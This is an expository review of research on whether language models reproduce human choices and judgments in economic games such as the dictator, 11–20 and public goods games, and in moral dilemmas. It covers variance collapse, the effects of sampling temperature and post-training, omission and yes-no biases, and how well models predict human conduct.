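Variance collapse also occurs in the 11–20 money request game, which isn't about fairness. Arad and Rubinstein introduced the game in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra. Asking for 20 is safe, but a player who expects the other to do so should ask for 19 and get 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on.

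No single request can be best for everybody. If all players ask for 19, anyone who switches to 18 gets 38. In equilibrium, players have to vary their requests: 5% ask for 20, 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17, 25% for 16 and 25% for 15. Each of these requests then earns 20 shekels on average, so nobody gains by switching. A model that always gives the same answer therefore matches neither the way people play nor the equilibrium.

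In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models play this game 1,000 times each and compared their requests with those of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 participants. People most often asked for 17. The more advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, and all eight models' distributions of requests differed significantly from the human one.

Unlike the other models, GPT-3.5 gave answers that varied more than people's. It often chose 12, 15 or 16, and its explanations suggest that it misread the rules and believed these were the highest requests that guaranteed a profit. A wide spread can come from confusion, so matching the size of the human spread isn't enough either. All the models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well understand the game better.

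Many researchers who simulate people with models don't check how much the responses vary. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 such studies. Fourteen compared the models with human data. All fourteen compared means, but only nine compared variance, and seven of those nine found less variance in the models than among people.

### One character among many writers

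Wu and colleagues argue that models' choices vary less because training base models to predict text rewards mainstream expressions and suppresses unusual ones, producing an "average persona". In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) also blame next-token prediction, along with later training on what users prefer.

The first part of this explanation is doubtful. During prediction training, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose the training texts report gifts of $0, $25 and $50 in the proportions of the example. A model that matches those proportions has an average penalty of 1.03. One that puts 98% on $50 and 1% on each of the others has an average penalty of 2.31, because its penalty is large whenever a text reports $0 or $25. Prediction training therefore discourages a model from giving nearly the same answer every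 time. It can still leave a model with too few selfish answers if the texts are skewed because selfish people seldom write about what they kept.

A chatbot's role is a better explanation. A base model that continues an anonymous text has to allow for many possible writers. In a chat, the next speaker is one particular character, a helpful assistant, so most of the variety between writers should disappear. Anthis and colleagues add that assistants tend to be more positive and subservient than typical people.

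Ou and colleagues' results support this. ChatGPT-4 sent about half its points when they gave it no character, 23% when they told it to be selfish and 73% when they told it to be unselfish. Across the experiment, changing the character altered the results two to two and a half times as much as changing the model. The models could evidently act like different kinds of players, but they didn't do so unprompted.

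### Can sampling settings restore the variety?

Researchers can also make a model's answers more or less varied with a setting called *temperature*, usually written T. If the model gives answer i the probability pᵢ, the probability that it actually produces that answer is

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A low temperature can make a well-calibrated model look as if it had failed to learn the variety in people's answers. A model that had learned the example's proportions perfectly would give $50 in 50% of its answers at T = 1, 66% at T = 0.5, and 92% at T = 0.2.

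Raising the temperature adds much less variation when a model already gives one answer nearly all the probability. If the alternative has a probability of one in 1,000, a temperature of 1.3 raises it only to about one in 200. Gao and colleagues got approximately the same results at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, so temperature is unlikely to explain the lack of variation they found.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested temperature more thoroughly, in 360 combinations with model size, numerical precision, wording and later training. All the models came from the Qwen 2.5 family. In the first round of a public goods game, a higher temperature spread the models' contributions more widely around a single peak, whereas people's contributions form several groups. In a second game, players guess a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds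 of the average wins. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, while people's guesses cluster in several places and average about 37.

When Teo pooled answers from differently configured models, a measure of relative spread rose from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. This fits the view that a single model lacks the variety found between individuals. Models from different companies also differ from one another, as Polachek and colleagues found with the ten they tested. Mixing models is one possible remedy, but a mixture with the right spread may still have the wrong proportion of each kind of player.

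### How later training narrows the answers

Under the formula that Shapira and colleagues give for training on ratings, a slight preference among evaluators can become near-unanimity in the model's choices. The difference between two answers' scores usually represents the logarithm of the odds that evaluators prefer one to the other. Suppose 55% of evaluators prefer an equal split to keeping everything, and the model starts out equally likely to choose either. The scores then differ by about 0.2. If β, which sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point, is 0.05, the trained model chooses the equal split 98% of the time, even though 45% of evaluators preferred keeping everything.

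That value of β comes from an experiment by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a model to summarise Reddit posts by imitating examples, then trained it further on human preferences to make a second version. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The second version's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning, but they contradicted one another about as often as the first version's. In initial tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful difference, and they suspect this is because their measures did not work well on the longer answers.

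Under the formula, a larger penalty for moving away from the model's starting point should preserve variety, but when they increased the penalty, the summaries became even less varied. The formula describes the ideal outcome of training, and real training evidently does something else as well.

Training a model to imitate examples can reduce the variety of its answers even more than training it on preferences. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training and measured how much the answers to each prompt differed in meaning. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through all three stages of post-training, while a group of models called RL-Zero went through only the last. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

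| Version | Imitating examples | Learning from better and worse answers | Rewards for correct answers and similar goals | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from reasoning written by only two other models, while Instruct learned from a broader mix, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the data. Think lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested moral and political topics. In some tasks its vocabulary became more varied while its meaning became less varied, so a chatbot that explains an equal split in 30 different ways may still give the same answer every time. Switching off Think's written reasoning restored almost none of the diversity.

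Some of the lost variety was mistakes. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports that the base version of Llama 3 8B was 3.15 times as diverse as the aligned version, which scored 5.95 times as high on quality. Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of variety from the gain in quality by counting only correct answers. 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. In the dictator game, however, every choice is valid, so giving nothing isn't an error that training should remove.

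Training that narrows a model's answers in one area can also narrow them in others. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. When the models learned by imitation, they soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those on work and family, topics left out of the training. With more training, they also became worse at taking the opposite side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to it. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the effect should be weaker in ordinary assistants. But the result suggests that a model whose answers have narrowed may be unable to represent the missing views even when asked.

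Further training doesn't have to make a model's choices less varied. In Teo's public goods game, the assistant versions of Qwen contributed more in the first round than the base versions did, but their contributions were just as spread out. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models sometimes vary more than the human data they should match, depending on the model and the dataset. Fine-tuning on examples brought their variety closer to that of the human data, whether they had started with too much or too little. The variety of the examples, and how hard the training pushes towards the preferred answer, seem to matter more than whether a model has had further training.

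### What a simulation loses

A simulation that contains only average people can give the wrong result even when the average is right. Wu and colleagues cite the threshold models of the sociologist Mark Granovetter, in which people act once enough others have done so. Suppose one person in a group of 100 contributes to a common pot unconditionally, a second contributes once one other person has, a third once two others have, and so on. Everyone ends up contributing. If the group were instead 100 copies of its average member, who waits for 49.5 others, nobody would contribute. Removing only the unconditional giver from the original group would also leave nobody contributing, because everyone else waits for someone to go first.

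A simulation without selfish people leads to a different error. If nobody in a simulated public goods game holds money back, a rule that punishes people for doing so will seem useless, although it might be essential in a real group.

Wu and colleagues accept that simulations with too little variance can support broad claims about how groups behave if the mean is right, but not claims about exact proportions or individual decisions. The threshold example shows that even a broad claim can be wrong when the mean is right. Wu and colleagues recognise that some questions depend on variance more than others, and a study of who starts a collective effort depends on it heavily.

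Copies of one model can also appear to cooperate when they simply tend to make the same choice. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* put 24 copies of a model in a game where randomly paired players each propose a name from a list of ten and try to match. The copies soon settled on a shared name, apparently without negotiation. When each copy saw the list in a different order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Much of the quick agreement had come from copies that tended to pick the same name from the start.

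### Why a uniform answer can look like an ideal

A chatbot that splits the money equally every time seems to be following a principle, because a rule of fairness is supposed to be the same for everyone. One that gave $30 every time would seem odd, even though its choices would vary just as little. The impression of principle therefore comes from the equal split rather than from the lack of variety.

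Developers have good reason to want uniform answers. An assistant that perfectly reproduced the 100 people in the example would keep all the money in three conversations out of ten, which would make it a worse assistant even though it represented people more accurately. Evaluators may also make answers more uniform without meaning to. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a finding that evaluators tend to favour conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct.

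In the example, the most common gift is also the fair one, so a model that always gave $50 could be following a norm or repeating what most people do. The ultimatum game has the same ambiguity, because $50 was the students' most common offer. In the dictator game, the students gave another amount more often than $50. A model that repeated their most common choice would have given that amount, so GPT-4's equal split fits better with the fairness people profess. But the texts GPT-4 learned from may describe equal splits more often than they occur in a classroom, and unpaid people in other experiments also clustered around half.

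## In moral scenarios, do models match people's judgments or their choices?

Models come close to people's average judgments of right and wrong, but their choices in moral scenarios often differ from people's. In most of these studies the human choices are hypothetical, so a model that matched them perfectly would still match only what people say they would do.

### Agreement about right and wrong

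The best-known result comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). GPT-3.5 rated 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. *How are those AI participants doing anyway?* explains that each prompt included four worked examples from a separate set of 16. These examples may have helped the model use the scale as people do. Kurt Gray, one of the researchers, wondered in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) whether scientists still need to ask people such questions if a model gives the same answers.

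The ratings measure professed morality, since people give up nothing by calling an action wrong. In FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment with electric shocks, people deciding with real money kept far more of it than people who only read about the choice said they would. A model could predict exactly how wrong people think it is to keep the money and still fail to predict how much they keep.

A high correlation doesn't even mean that the ratings agree. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues had used, with the average ratings of 940 people for 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The correlation was high, but Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports clear gaps in 52 of the 60 situations. ChatGPT tended to rate good and neutral actions as better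 than people did, and bad actions as worse. An invented example shows how both results can be true:

| | Theft | White lie | Small favour | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 |

The correlation here is exactly 1, although each of the model's ratings is twice as extreme as the human one. It would still be 1 if the model also rated everything a point higher. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares effect sizes in models and people with a stricter measure, Lin's concordance coefficient, which is lower when the two sets of values differ in level or spread. The coefficient is 0.80 for the ratings in the table and would be 0.74 if the model added the extra point.

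The correlation also depends on the mix of scenarios. Suppose the human averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the model's rating is always the human average plus some random error. A correlation of 0.95 then implies a typical error of about 0.66 points. Among contested scenarios, where the human averages might have a standard deviation of only half a point, the same error would reduce the correlation to about 0.6. A high correlation on a test with many easy comparisons, such as murder versus helping a neighbour, is therefore weak evidence that a model matches people's judgments in hard cases.

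The average also depends on which people it includes. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimated those of non-Western ones.

### Altruism, inaction and the word "no"

Models can agree with people much less when the question is what to do. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) found that GPT's decisions in trolley-type dilemmas differed markedly from those of human subjects. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) identified some of the ways models' choices differ from people's.

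Their first study gave 22 realistic scenarios to four models and to 285 people from a representative US sample. Nine were collective-action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought, in which self-interest conflicted with the greater good. In the other thirteen, the option with the best overall results conflicted with a moral rule. The researchers asked the models either to emulate people's decisions or to advise on them, so the answers are not quite the models' own choices. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

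In the collective-action problems, the models were more altruistic than people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports results for questions about helping others, which the researchers worded in two ways. In one version the altruistic option required action, such as quitting a job, and in the other it meant carrying on as before. People chose the altruistic option about half the time in both versions. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

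A preference for inaction alone can't explain this pattern, because it would have made the models less altruistic than people whenever altruism required action. The simplest explanation is that the models favoured both altruism and inaction. The two tendencies cancelled out in the first version and reinforced each other in the second. A study using only the first version would have found the models no more altruistic than people.

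In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people did, a preference psychologists call *omission bias*. The models favoured inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for rules can't explain the preference.

In two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, most of the models were biased towards answering "no", a tendency people didn't share. In an example from 404 Media, somebody is on an important call when their roommate needs help. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it. In everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", rewording the question in this way changed people's decisions by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. A fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the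 chatbot but not in the base model.

The human participants also only read the scenarios and answered, so the models' greater altruism can't be due to people protecting real money or comfort. People often give away less when a choice is real, so models that are more altruistic than people's hypothetical answers are probably even further from how people act. The same may apply to inaction. In the mouse experiment at Ghent, students who stood in front of the cages were less than half as likely to leave the button alone as those who only read about the dilemma. If that holds for other dilemmas, a model that favours inaction more than readers do is further still from people who face the real choice.

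### Does a yes-or-no answer reveal a judgment?

The wording of a question can affect a model's answer so strongly that the answer is weak evidence of any moral view. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' responses. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

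Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tried to measure omission bias separately from views about the outcome. In one of their 218 scenarios, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In one version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the model must say whether to give it. In the other, the friend is about to go ahead, and the model must say whether to intervene. Declining to act in both versions leads to opposite outcomes for the deer, so it can't reflect a consistent view about whether the deer should die. The share of scenarios in which a model declined to act both times ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, and it was lower for the larger model in each of three families.

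These rates are probably higher than ordinary dilemmas would produce. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated followers of different ethical theories disagreed, and the rate averaged about 30% in those but only 12% in a sample of the rejected ones. Inaction also always means answering "no", so a tendency to say "no" would look the same as a reluctance to act.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated several such influences in 1.35 million trials with ten recent models. Huang varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing a course of action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were words or neutral labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without extended reasoning, had the largest yes-no bias, at 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. A pull towards the word "no" accounted for 0.70 and the order of the answers for the other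 0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias on the usual test, but with neutral labels it had a clear preference for approving whatever course the question named. Newer models therefore do not all share the tendency to say "no" that Cheung and colleagues found.

Models may still have fairly stable judgments that this format obscures. Huang let models state a decision in their own words and had another model classify it. The classified decisions agreed well with numerical ratings the models had given separately (median correlation 0.87).

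Not all models prefer inaction. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), researchers asked two models 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. The reasoning model o1-mini answered yes 99.2% of the time. When asked about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini did 40.1% of the time.

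### Who should get the kidney?

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked language models for both judgments and choices about the same kind of case. Two patients need a kidney, but only one kidney is available. Patient B has a habit that can damage the kidneys, such as smoking or heavy drinking, and Patient A does not. The questions came from a 2024 study of people by Chan and colleagues. Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Each configuration answered as a simulated participant in ten separate sessions for each version of the scenario.

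| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is B responsible for the habit? (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Is B responsible for the organ failure? (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Is B responsible for not getting the kidney? (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Would it be unfair to decide on the basis of the habit? (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Who should get the kidney? Patient A | 68% | 9% with reasoning, 25% without |
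| Who should get the kidney? Decide randomly | About 29% | 83% |

Models and people agree almost perfectly about who is to blame for the habit, but disagree about how that should affect who gets the kidney. Where reasoning could be switched on, it raised most models' responsibility ratings, bringing them closer to people's, but did not make the models more likely to favour Patient A. Exceptions included Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose Patient A, and GPT-5.4 mini, which gave the kidney to Patient B in about a fifth of its answers, compared with only 3% of people.

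The gap between the models' judgments and choices is smaller than the first row suggests. In the scenarios that asked who should get the kidney, Patient B had already quit the habit and had the same medical outlook as Patient A. In the other set of scenarios, when Patient B had quit, models rated Patient B's responsibility for not getting the kidney at only 2.92, just below the neutral point of 3. Choosing randomly follows naturally from that judgment. People's rating was about 3.2, if the published average weights both versions equally, so a small difference between people and models in judgment accompanied a very large difference in choice.

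Hosseini and colleagues call the allocation a consequential decision, but nobody received a kidney, and the question was who *should* receive it. The human answers are therefore professed morality, just like the ratings of blame. The study compares two kinds of moral opinion, and the models share only one of them with most people. The models' choices also match their stated values, since they say it would be unfair to decide on the basis of the habit and then decline to do so. Hosseini and colleagues likewise distinguish their result from cases in which a model's stated values and choices conflict.

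The models' answers resemble the principles of medical ethics more than ordinary opinion. People's ratings hardly changed with whether Patient B could have known about the health risk. The models assigned Patient B much less responsibility when there was no easy way of knowing, as the principle of informed consent would suggest. Models without reasoning favoured Patient A in 37% of answers when Patient B had known the risk, but in only 13% when Patient B could not easily have found out. In a similar scenario about hip surgery, where smoking makes recovery harder but doesn't cause the disease, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning favoured the non-smoker 85% of the time, whereas it chose randomly every time in the kidney scenario. That would make sense if it accepted the chance of a good recovery as a reason but not past behaviour, although across all models the difference between the scenarios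 wasn't statistically significant.

This preference for chance may also be limited to cases like these. Hosseini and colleagues note that models rarely chose to flip a coin in an earlier study of kidney allocation. They think the results differed because the two patients in their own study were identical apart from the habit.

### Simulated obedience and the problem of recall

Comparing models with people's conduct requires a study in which people faced a choice they believed was real. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which the participants believed were genuine. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had models simulate a whole sample of participants in this experiment rather than a single person, a procedure they call a Turing Experiment.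 The more recent models reproduced Milgram's finding, as well as the established findings for the ultimatum game and for sentences whose grammar misleads readers.

The model appears to match how people act here, since few people would say they were willing to shock a stranger because a scientist told them to. But the model was writing what simulated participants would do, so the result is a prediction about people rather than the model's own choice. Milgram's experiment is also described in many textbooks and articles, so a model could reproduce the outcome from those accounts without having learned anything general about how people respond to authority.

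Dillion and colleagues checked for a similar problem. They gave GPT-3.5 the beginning of a scenario and compared its continuation with the original. Because the two differed, they argued that the model had not memorised the material. This test can detect word-for-word recall, but a model may have learned how an experiment turned out without being able to reproduce its instructions. That risk is probably small for the 464 scenarios, because few texts discuss the average rating of any one of them. It is serious for Milgram's experiment, because the result is far better known than the exact wording of the procedure.

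Another experiment by Aher and colleagues shows how a model's knowledge can make its simulation of people less realistic. They tested the wisdom of crowds, in which many people guess a quantity and their errors largely cancel out. Some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave answers too accurate for the people they were simulating, which the researchers call a "hyper-accuracy distortion".

Work by Liu and colleagues suggests, however, that a model can know a finding and still not reproduce it when it answers as a participant. They had ten models take part in reconstructions of 12 classic studies, which they chose partly because other researchers had replicated the effects. The models had very probably encountered descriptions of these studies, yet their agreement with people about which effects exist was limited and inconsistent, and larger models were not reliably better. Most of the studies,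 though, concern thinking and social behaviour in general rather than moral conduct.

Researchers could rule out recall by running a new experiment with real consequences, such as a test on which people can cheat for money, and collecting the models' answers before publishing the results. A variation on a known experiment would also help if it changed people's behaviour in a way the published result doesn't suggest, because a model that had learned only that result would give the wrong answer.

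### From scenarios to conduct

A model's answers to moral scenarios are good evidence of which professed morality it resembles, provided that researchers vary the wording. They are only indirect evidence of whether it matches how people act. Researchers first have to compare the model's answers with people's hypothetical answers, and then work out how those hypothetical answers differ from what people do. No single correction can account for that difference, because people sometimes behave worse than hypothetical answers suggest and sometimes better.

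Scenario answers are more direct evidence of how chatbots give advice. For a person, reading about a dilemma is very different from facing it, but a chatbot may receive exactly the same text from a researcher who invented the roommate and from a user who has to decide whether to leave the call. If it tells the researcher to do nothing, it will probably tell the user the same. Maximilian Maier, one of Cheung's co-authors, told Dolan that it is still unclear how far such advice sways people's judgments in practice.

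## Can models predict conduct that they would not choose themselves?

Models often predict worse conduct from people than the models choose in their own answers. But several also predict more generosity and cooperation than people show.

A generous choice doesn't mean that a model has learned nothing about human selfishness, just as a teetotaller can know exactly how much other people drink. To separate knowledge from preference, researchers can ask a model for both its own choice and a prediction of people, then compare the two answers with what people did:

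own choice − conduct = (own choice − prediction) + (prediction − conduct)

Suppose a model gives away $50 of $100, while people with real money give $30. If the model predicts that people give $30, it describes them correctly but chooses differently, and the whole $20 difference reflects its own preference. If it predicts $50, the $20 difference is an error about people. "Preference" here means only a consistent difference between the model's choice and its prediction, since its choice has no consequences.

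The calculation needs all three numbers. Comparing a model's two answers can show that they differ, but not whether the prediction is right.

### Reporting a friend's crime

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) compares models' own choices with their predictions but does not measure how people actually act. The researchers gave six models scenarios in which somebody witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. Each crime had four levels of severity, with the fraud ranging from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a department's budget by $20,000. The culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. Different wordings brought the total to 1,296 prompts, divided equally among three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether the model reports it.

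The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, nearly always said that reporting the crime was right. Each model's median rate of "yes" answers was above 90% across the 16 combinations of the crime's severity and the witness's closeness to the culprit. The models also chose to report the crime more than 90% of the time on average, but when asked whether people report such crimes, they answered "yes" only about half the time. Severity and closeness affected these predictions much more than the other answers.

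In one scenario, the burglar was the witness's best friend. The reasoning model o3-mini judged it right to report the burglary because "personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act". Asked whether people actually report it, the model answered no, because loyalty to a friend "may override the impulse to report". The models evidently don't predict that people will always do what is right.

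The models could only answer yes or no, so the 50% figure is not a forecast that half of witnesses would report the crime. If, in each scenario, 60% of real witnesses would report it, a model could correctly answer "yes" every time and its figure would be 100%, whereas if 40% would, it could correctly answer "no" every time and its figure would be zero.

The researchers had no record of whether people actually reported such crimes, and they acknowledge that they can't assess the predictions' accuracy. Four annotators judged whether somebody *should* report the crime in 80 of the scenarios, and the models' answers correlated strongly with theirs. But the annotators' answers are professed morality, so they can't validate a prediction of conduct.

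In a further test, the researchers put the same questions to four versions of the open model Olmo. The share of answers predicting that people would report the crime ranged from 11% to 78% across the versions, so their predictions can't all be accurate. One version even predicted that people would report crimes more often than it rated reporting as right.

The question about the model's own choice is also odd, because a chatbot has no best friend and can't witness a burglary. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a usable answer to it only 82% of the time, versus more than 99% for each of the other two. The researchers attribute unusable answers mainly to technical failures, but such failures should have affected all three questions about equally.

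*Mind the Gap*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used the same dilemma and asked what the model would do, what people in that position would do, whether the user would report the crime, and whether the model would advise reporting it. The models' own reporting rates were again consistently higher than the rates they predicted for humans. The two papers share the same levels of severity and closeness and the same total of 1,296, so they probably come from one project and don't confirm each other independently.

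### GPT-4's forecast of the dictator game

Predictions of the dictator game are easier to check because researchers have run it with people many times. *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025) gathers 106 sets of instructions from experiments in 12 countries, along with the participants' decisions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o correctly identified three main types of player: those who keep everything, those who split equally and those who give everything away. But they predicted too little selfishness and too much altruism. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing failed to identify the three types.

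An earlier version of the study, *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2024), shows how large GPT-4's errors were. After giving the model each of 108 sets of instructions, the researchers asked it to imagine 1,000 people living in the country of the experiment and estimate how many would make each choice. Unlike yes-or-no predictions, these estimates can reflect differences between people.

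Under one set of instructions, participants in the United States could take as many of ten $1 bills as they liked and leave the rest for somebody else. GPT-4 estimated that, out of 1,000 people, 200 would take everything, 300 would leave less than half, 350 would split the money equally, 100 would leave more than half and 50 would leave it all. The average gift would be about $3.75.

The table compares GPT-4's predictions with people's choices. The averages come from 94 standard dictator games, and the other rows come from the 41 that had a full breakdown of choices.

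| | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Average share given away | 30.6% | 42.4% |
| Gave nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Gave exactly half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Gave everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 overestimated the average gift mostly because it predicted that too many people would give everything away. It overestimated their share by about 13 percentage points, which alone would raise the predicted average by 13 points. It also predicted too few equal splits, which lowered the average by about five points.

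The figure for equal splits is less reliable than the others. When GPT-4 gave one estimate for a range of choices, Capraro and colleagues spread it evenly over that range, which can move predicted choices away from exactly half. In the example with the $1 bills, they also record the share for an equal split as 5%, although GPT-4 had predicted 35%. This may be just a misprint, but the published abstract no longer includes the claim that GPT-4 underestimates people's aversion to inequality.

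GPT-4 itself gave away half in Mei and colleagues' experiment, 19.4 points more than the people in these 94 games. It gave 7.6 points more than it predicted people would give (the first bracket of the equation), and its prediction was 11.8 points too high (the second). About three-fifths of GPT-4's extra generosity therefore corresponds to its overestimate of how much people give. This division is rough because the two experiments used different prompts and perhaps different versions of the model.

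GPT-4's predicted average of 42% is close to what unpaid people gave on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. But the rest of its forecast doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned what people say they would give. GPT-4 predicted that far too many people would give everything away, whereas unpaid people in the £1 experiment on Prolific were less likely than paid ones to do so.

In eight versions of the game, dictators could also take money from the other player. GPT-4 correctly predicted that this option would lead fewer people to give anything and make equal splits rarer. It also predicted that dictators would still give money on average, but on average they took it.

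GPT-4's predictions were less accurate when players in the dictator game had to choose between giving everything and giving nothing. Six versions of this game differed only in the verb that described the choice. Just 5% of people made the altruistic choice when the instructions used "boost", compared with 29% when the selfish option was to "steal". GPT-4 predicted 37% and 55%. It correctly predicted that "steal" would produce the most altruism, but its errors were more than twice as large as in the standard game.

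GPT-4's predictions were also too generous for experiments available before 2021, when its training data ended. That data may have included some of the results, so a lack of information probably doesn't fully explain the errors.

### Too cooperative, or too rational

Expectations are harder to separate from preferences in the prisoner's dilemma. *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?* used a version in which one player moves first and the other responds. GPT-4 Turbo cooperated more than people did and also overestimated how much they would cooperate.

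Even a selfish player can have reason to cooperate if it expects the other player to reciprocate. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the second player reciprocates cooperation with probability q and always answers defection with defection, the first player can expect 2q from cooperating and 1 from defecting. A selfish first player should therefore cooperate whenever q is above one half. This means a model may cooperate because it overestimates how often people reciprocate rather than because it is kind.

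The second player's choice is more informative because that player already knows what the first one did. Capraro and colleagues chose the dictator game because it removes the problem entirely. GPT-4 Turbo's choices fit a formal model of preferences for fairness and efficiency that also explains how most people play, so optimism may not be the only reason it cooperated.

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini made the opposite error. They almost never cooperated, and they predicted too little cooperation from others. Like GPT-4 Turbo, they predicted that others would play roughly as they themselves did.

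Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found a similar match between predictions and choices in a task with no moral content, using 9,831 choices between gambles. In a choice between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12, for example, the gamble has the higher expected value, at $6, but a cautious person might still take the $5. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48.

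When GPT-4o chose for itself, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the rule, so its predictions and its own choices erred in much the same way. Written reasoning raised the correlation between its predictions and people's choices from 0.48 to 0.61, but also made the predictions much too rational. When Liu and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what people do.

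GPT-4o predicted that people would be more calculating in gambles and more altruistic in dictator games than they were. Both errors make people look better than they are. A general belief that people calculate what pays best can't explain both, because a calculating dictator who cares only about money keeps everything.

People make similar mistakes about one another. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues compared how models and people infer a person's preferences from their choices. People interpret others' choices as rational, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. A model's prediction may therefore reflect what people expect of one another, which can differ from both what they profess and what they do.

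### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models describe the range of human choices far better than they reproduce it when they play. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BehaviorBench*, using the MobLab students' choices in nine roles from economic games. In one test, they repeatedly asked each model for a first move. In the other, they asked it once for the distribution of choices in the population. The table shows how far people's choices would have to move, on average, to match each set of answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Fresh samples of the students' own answers would score about 2.

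| | Repeated moves | Description of people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |

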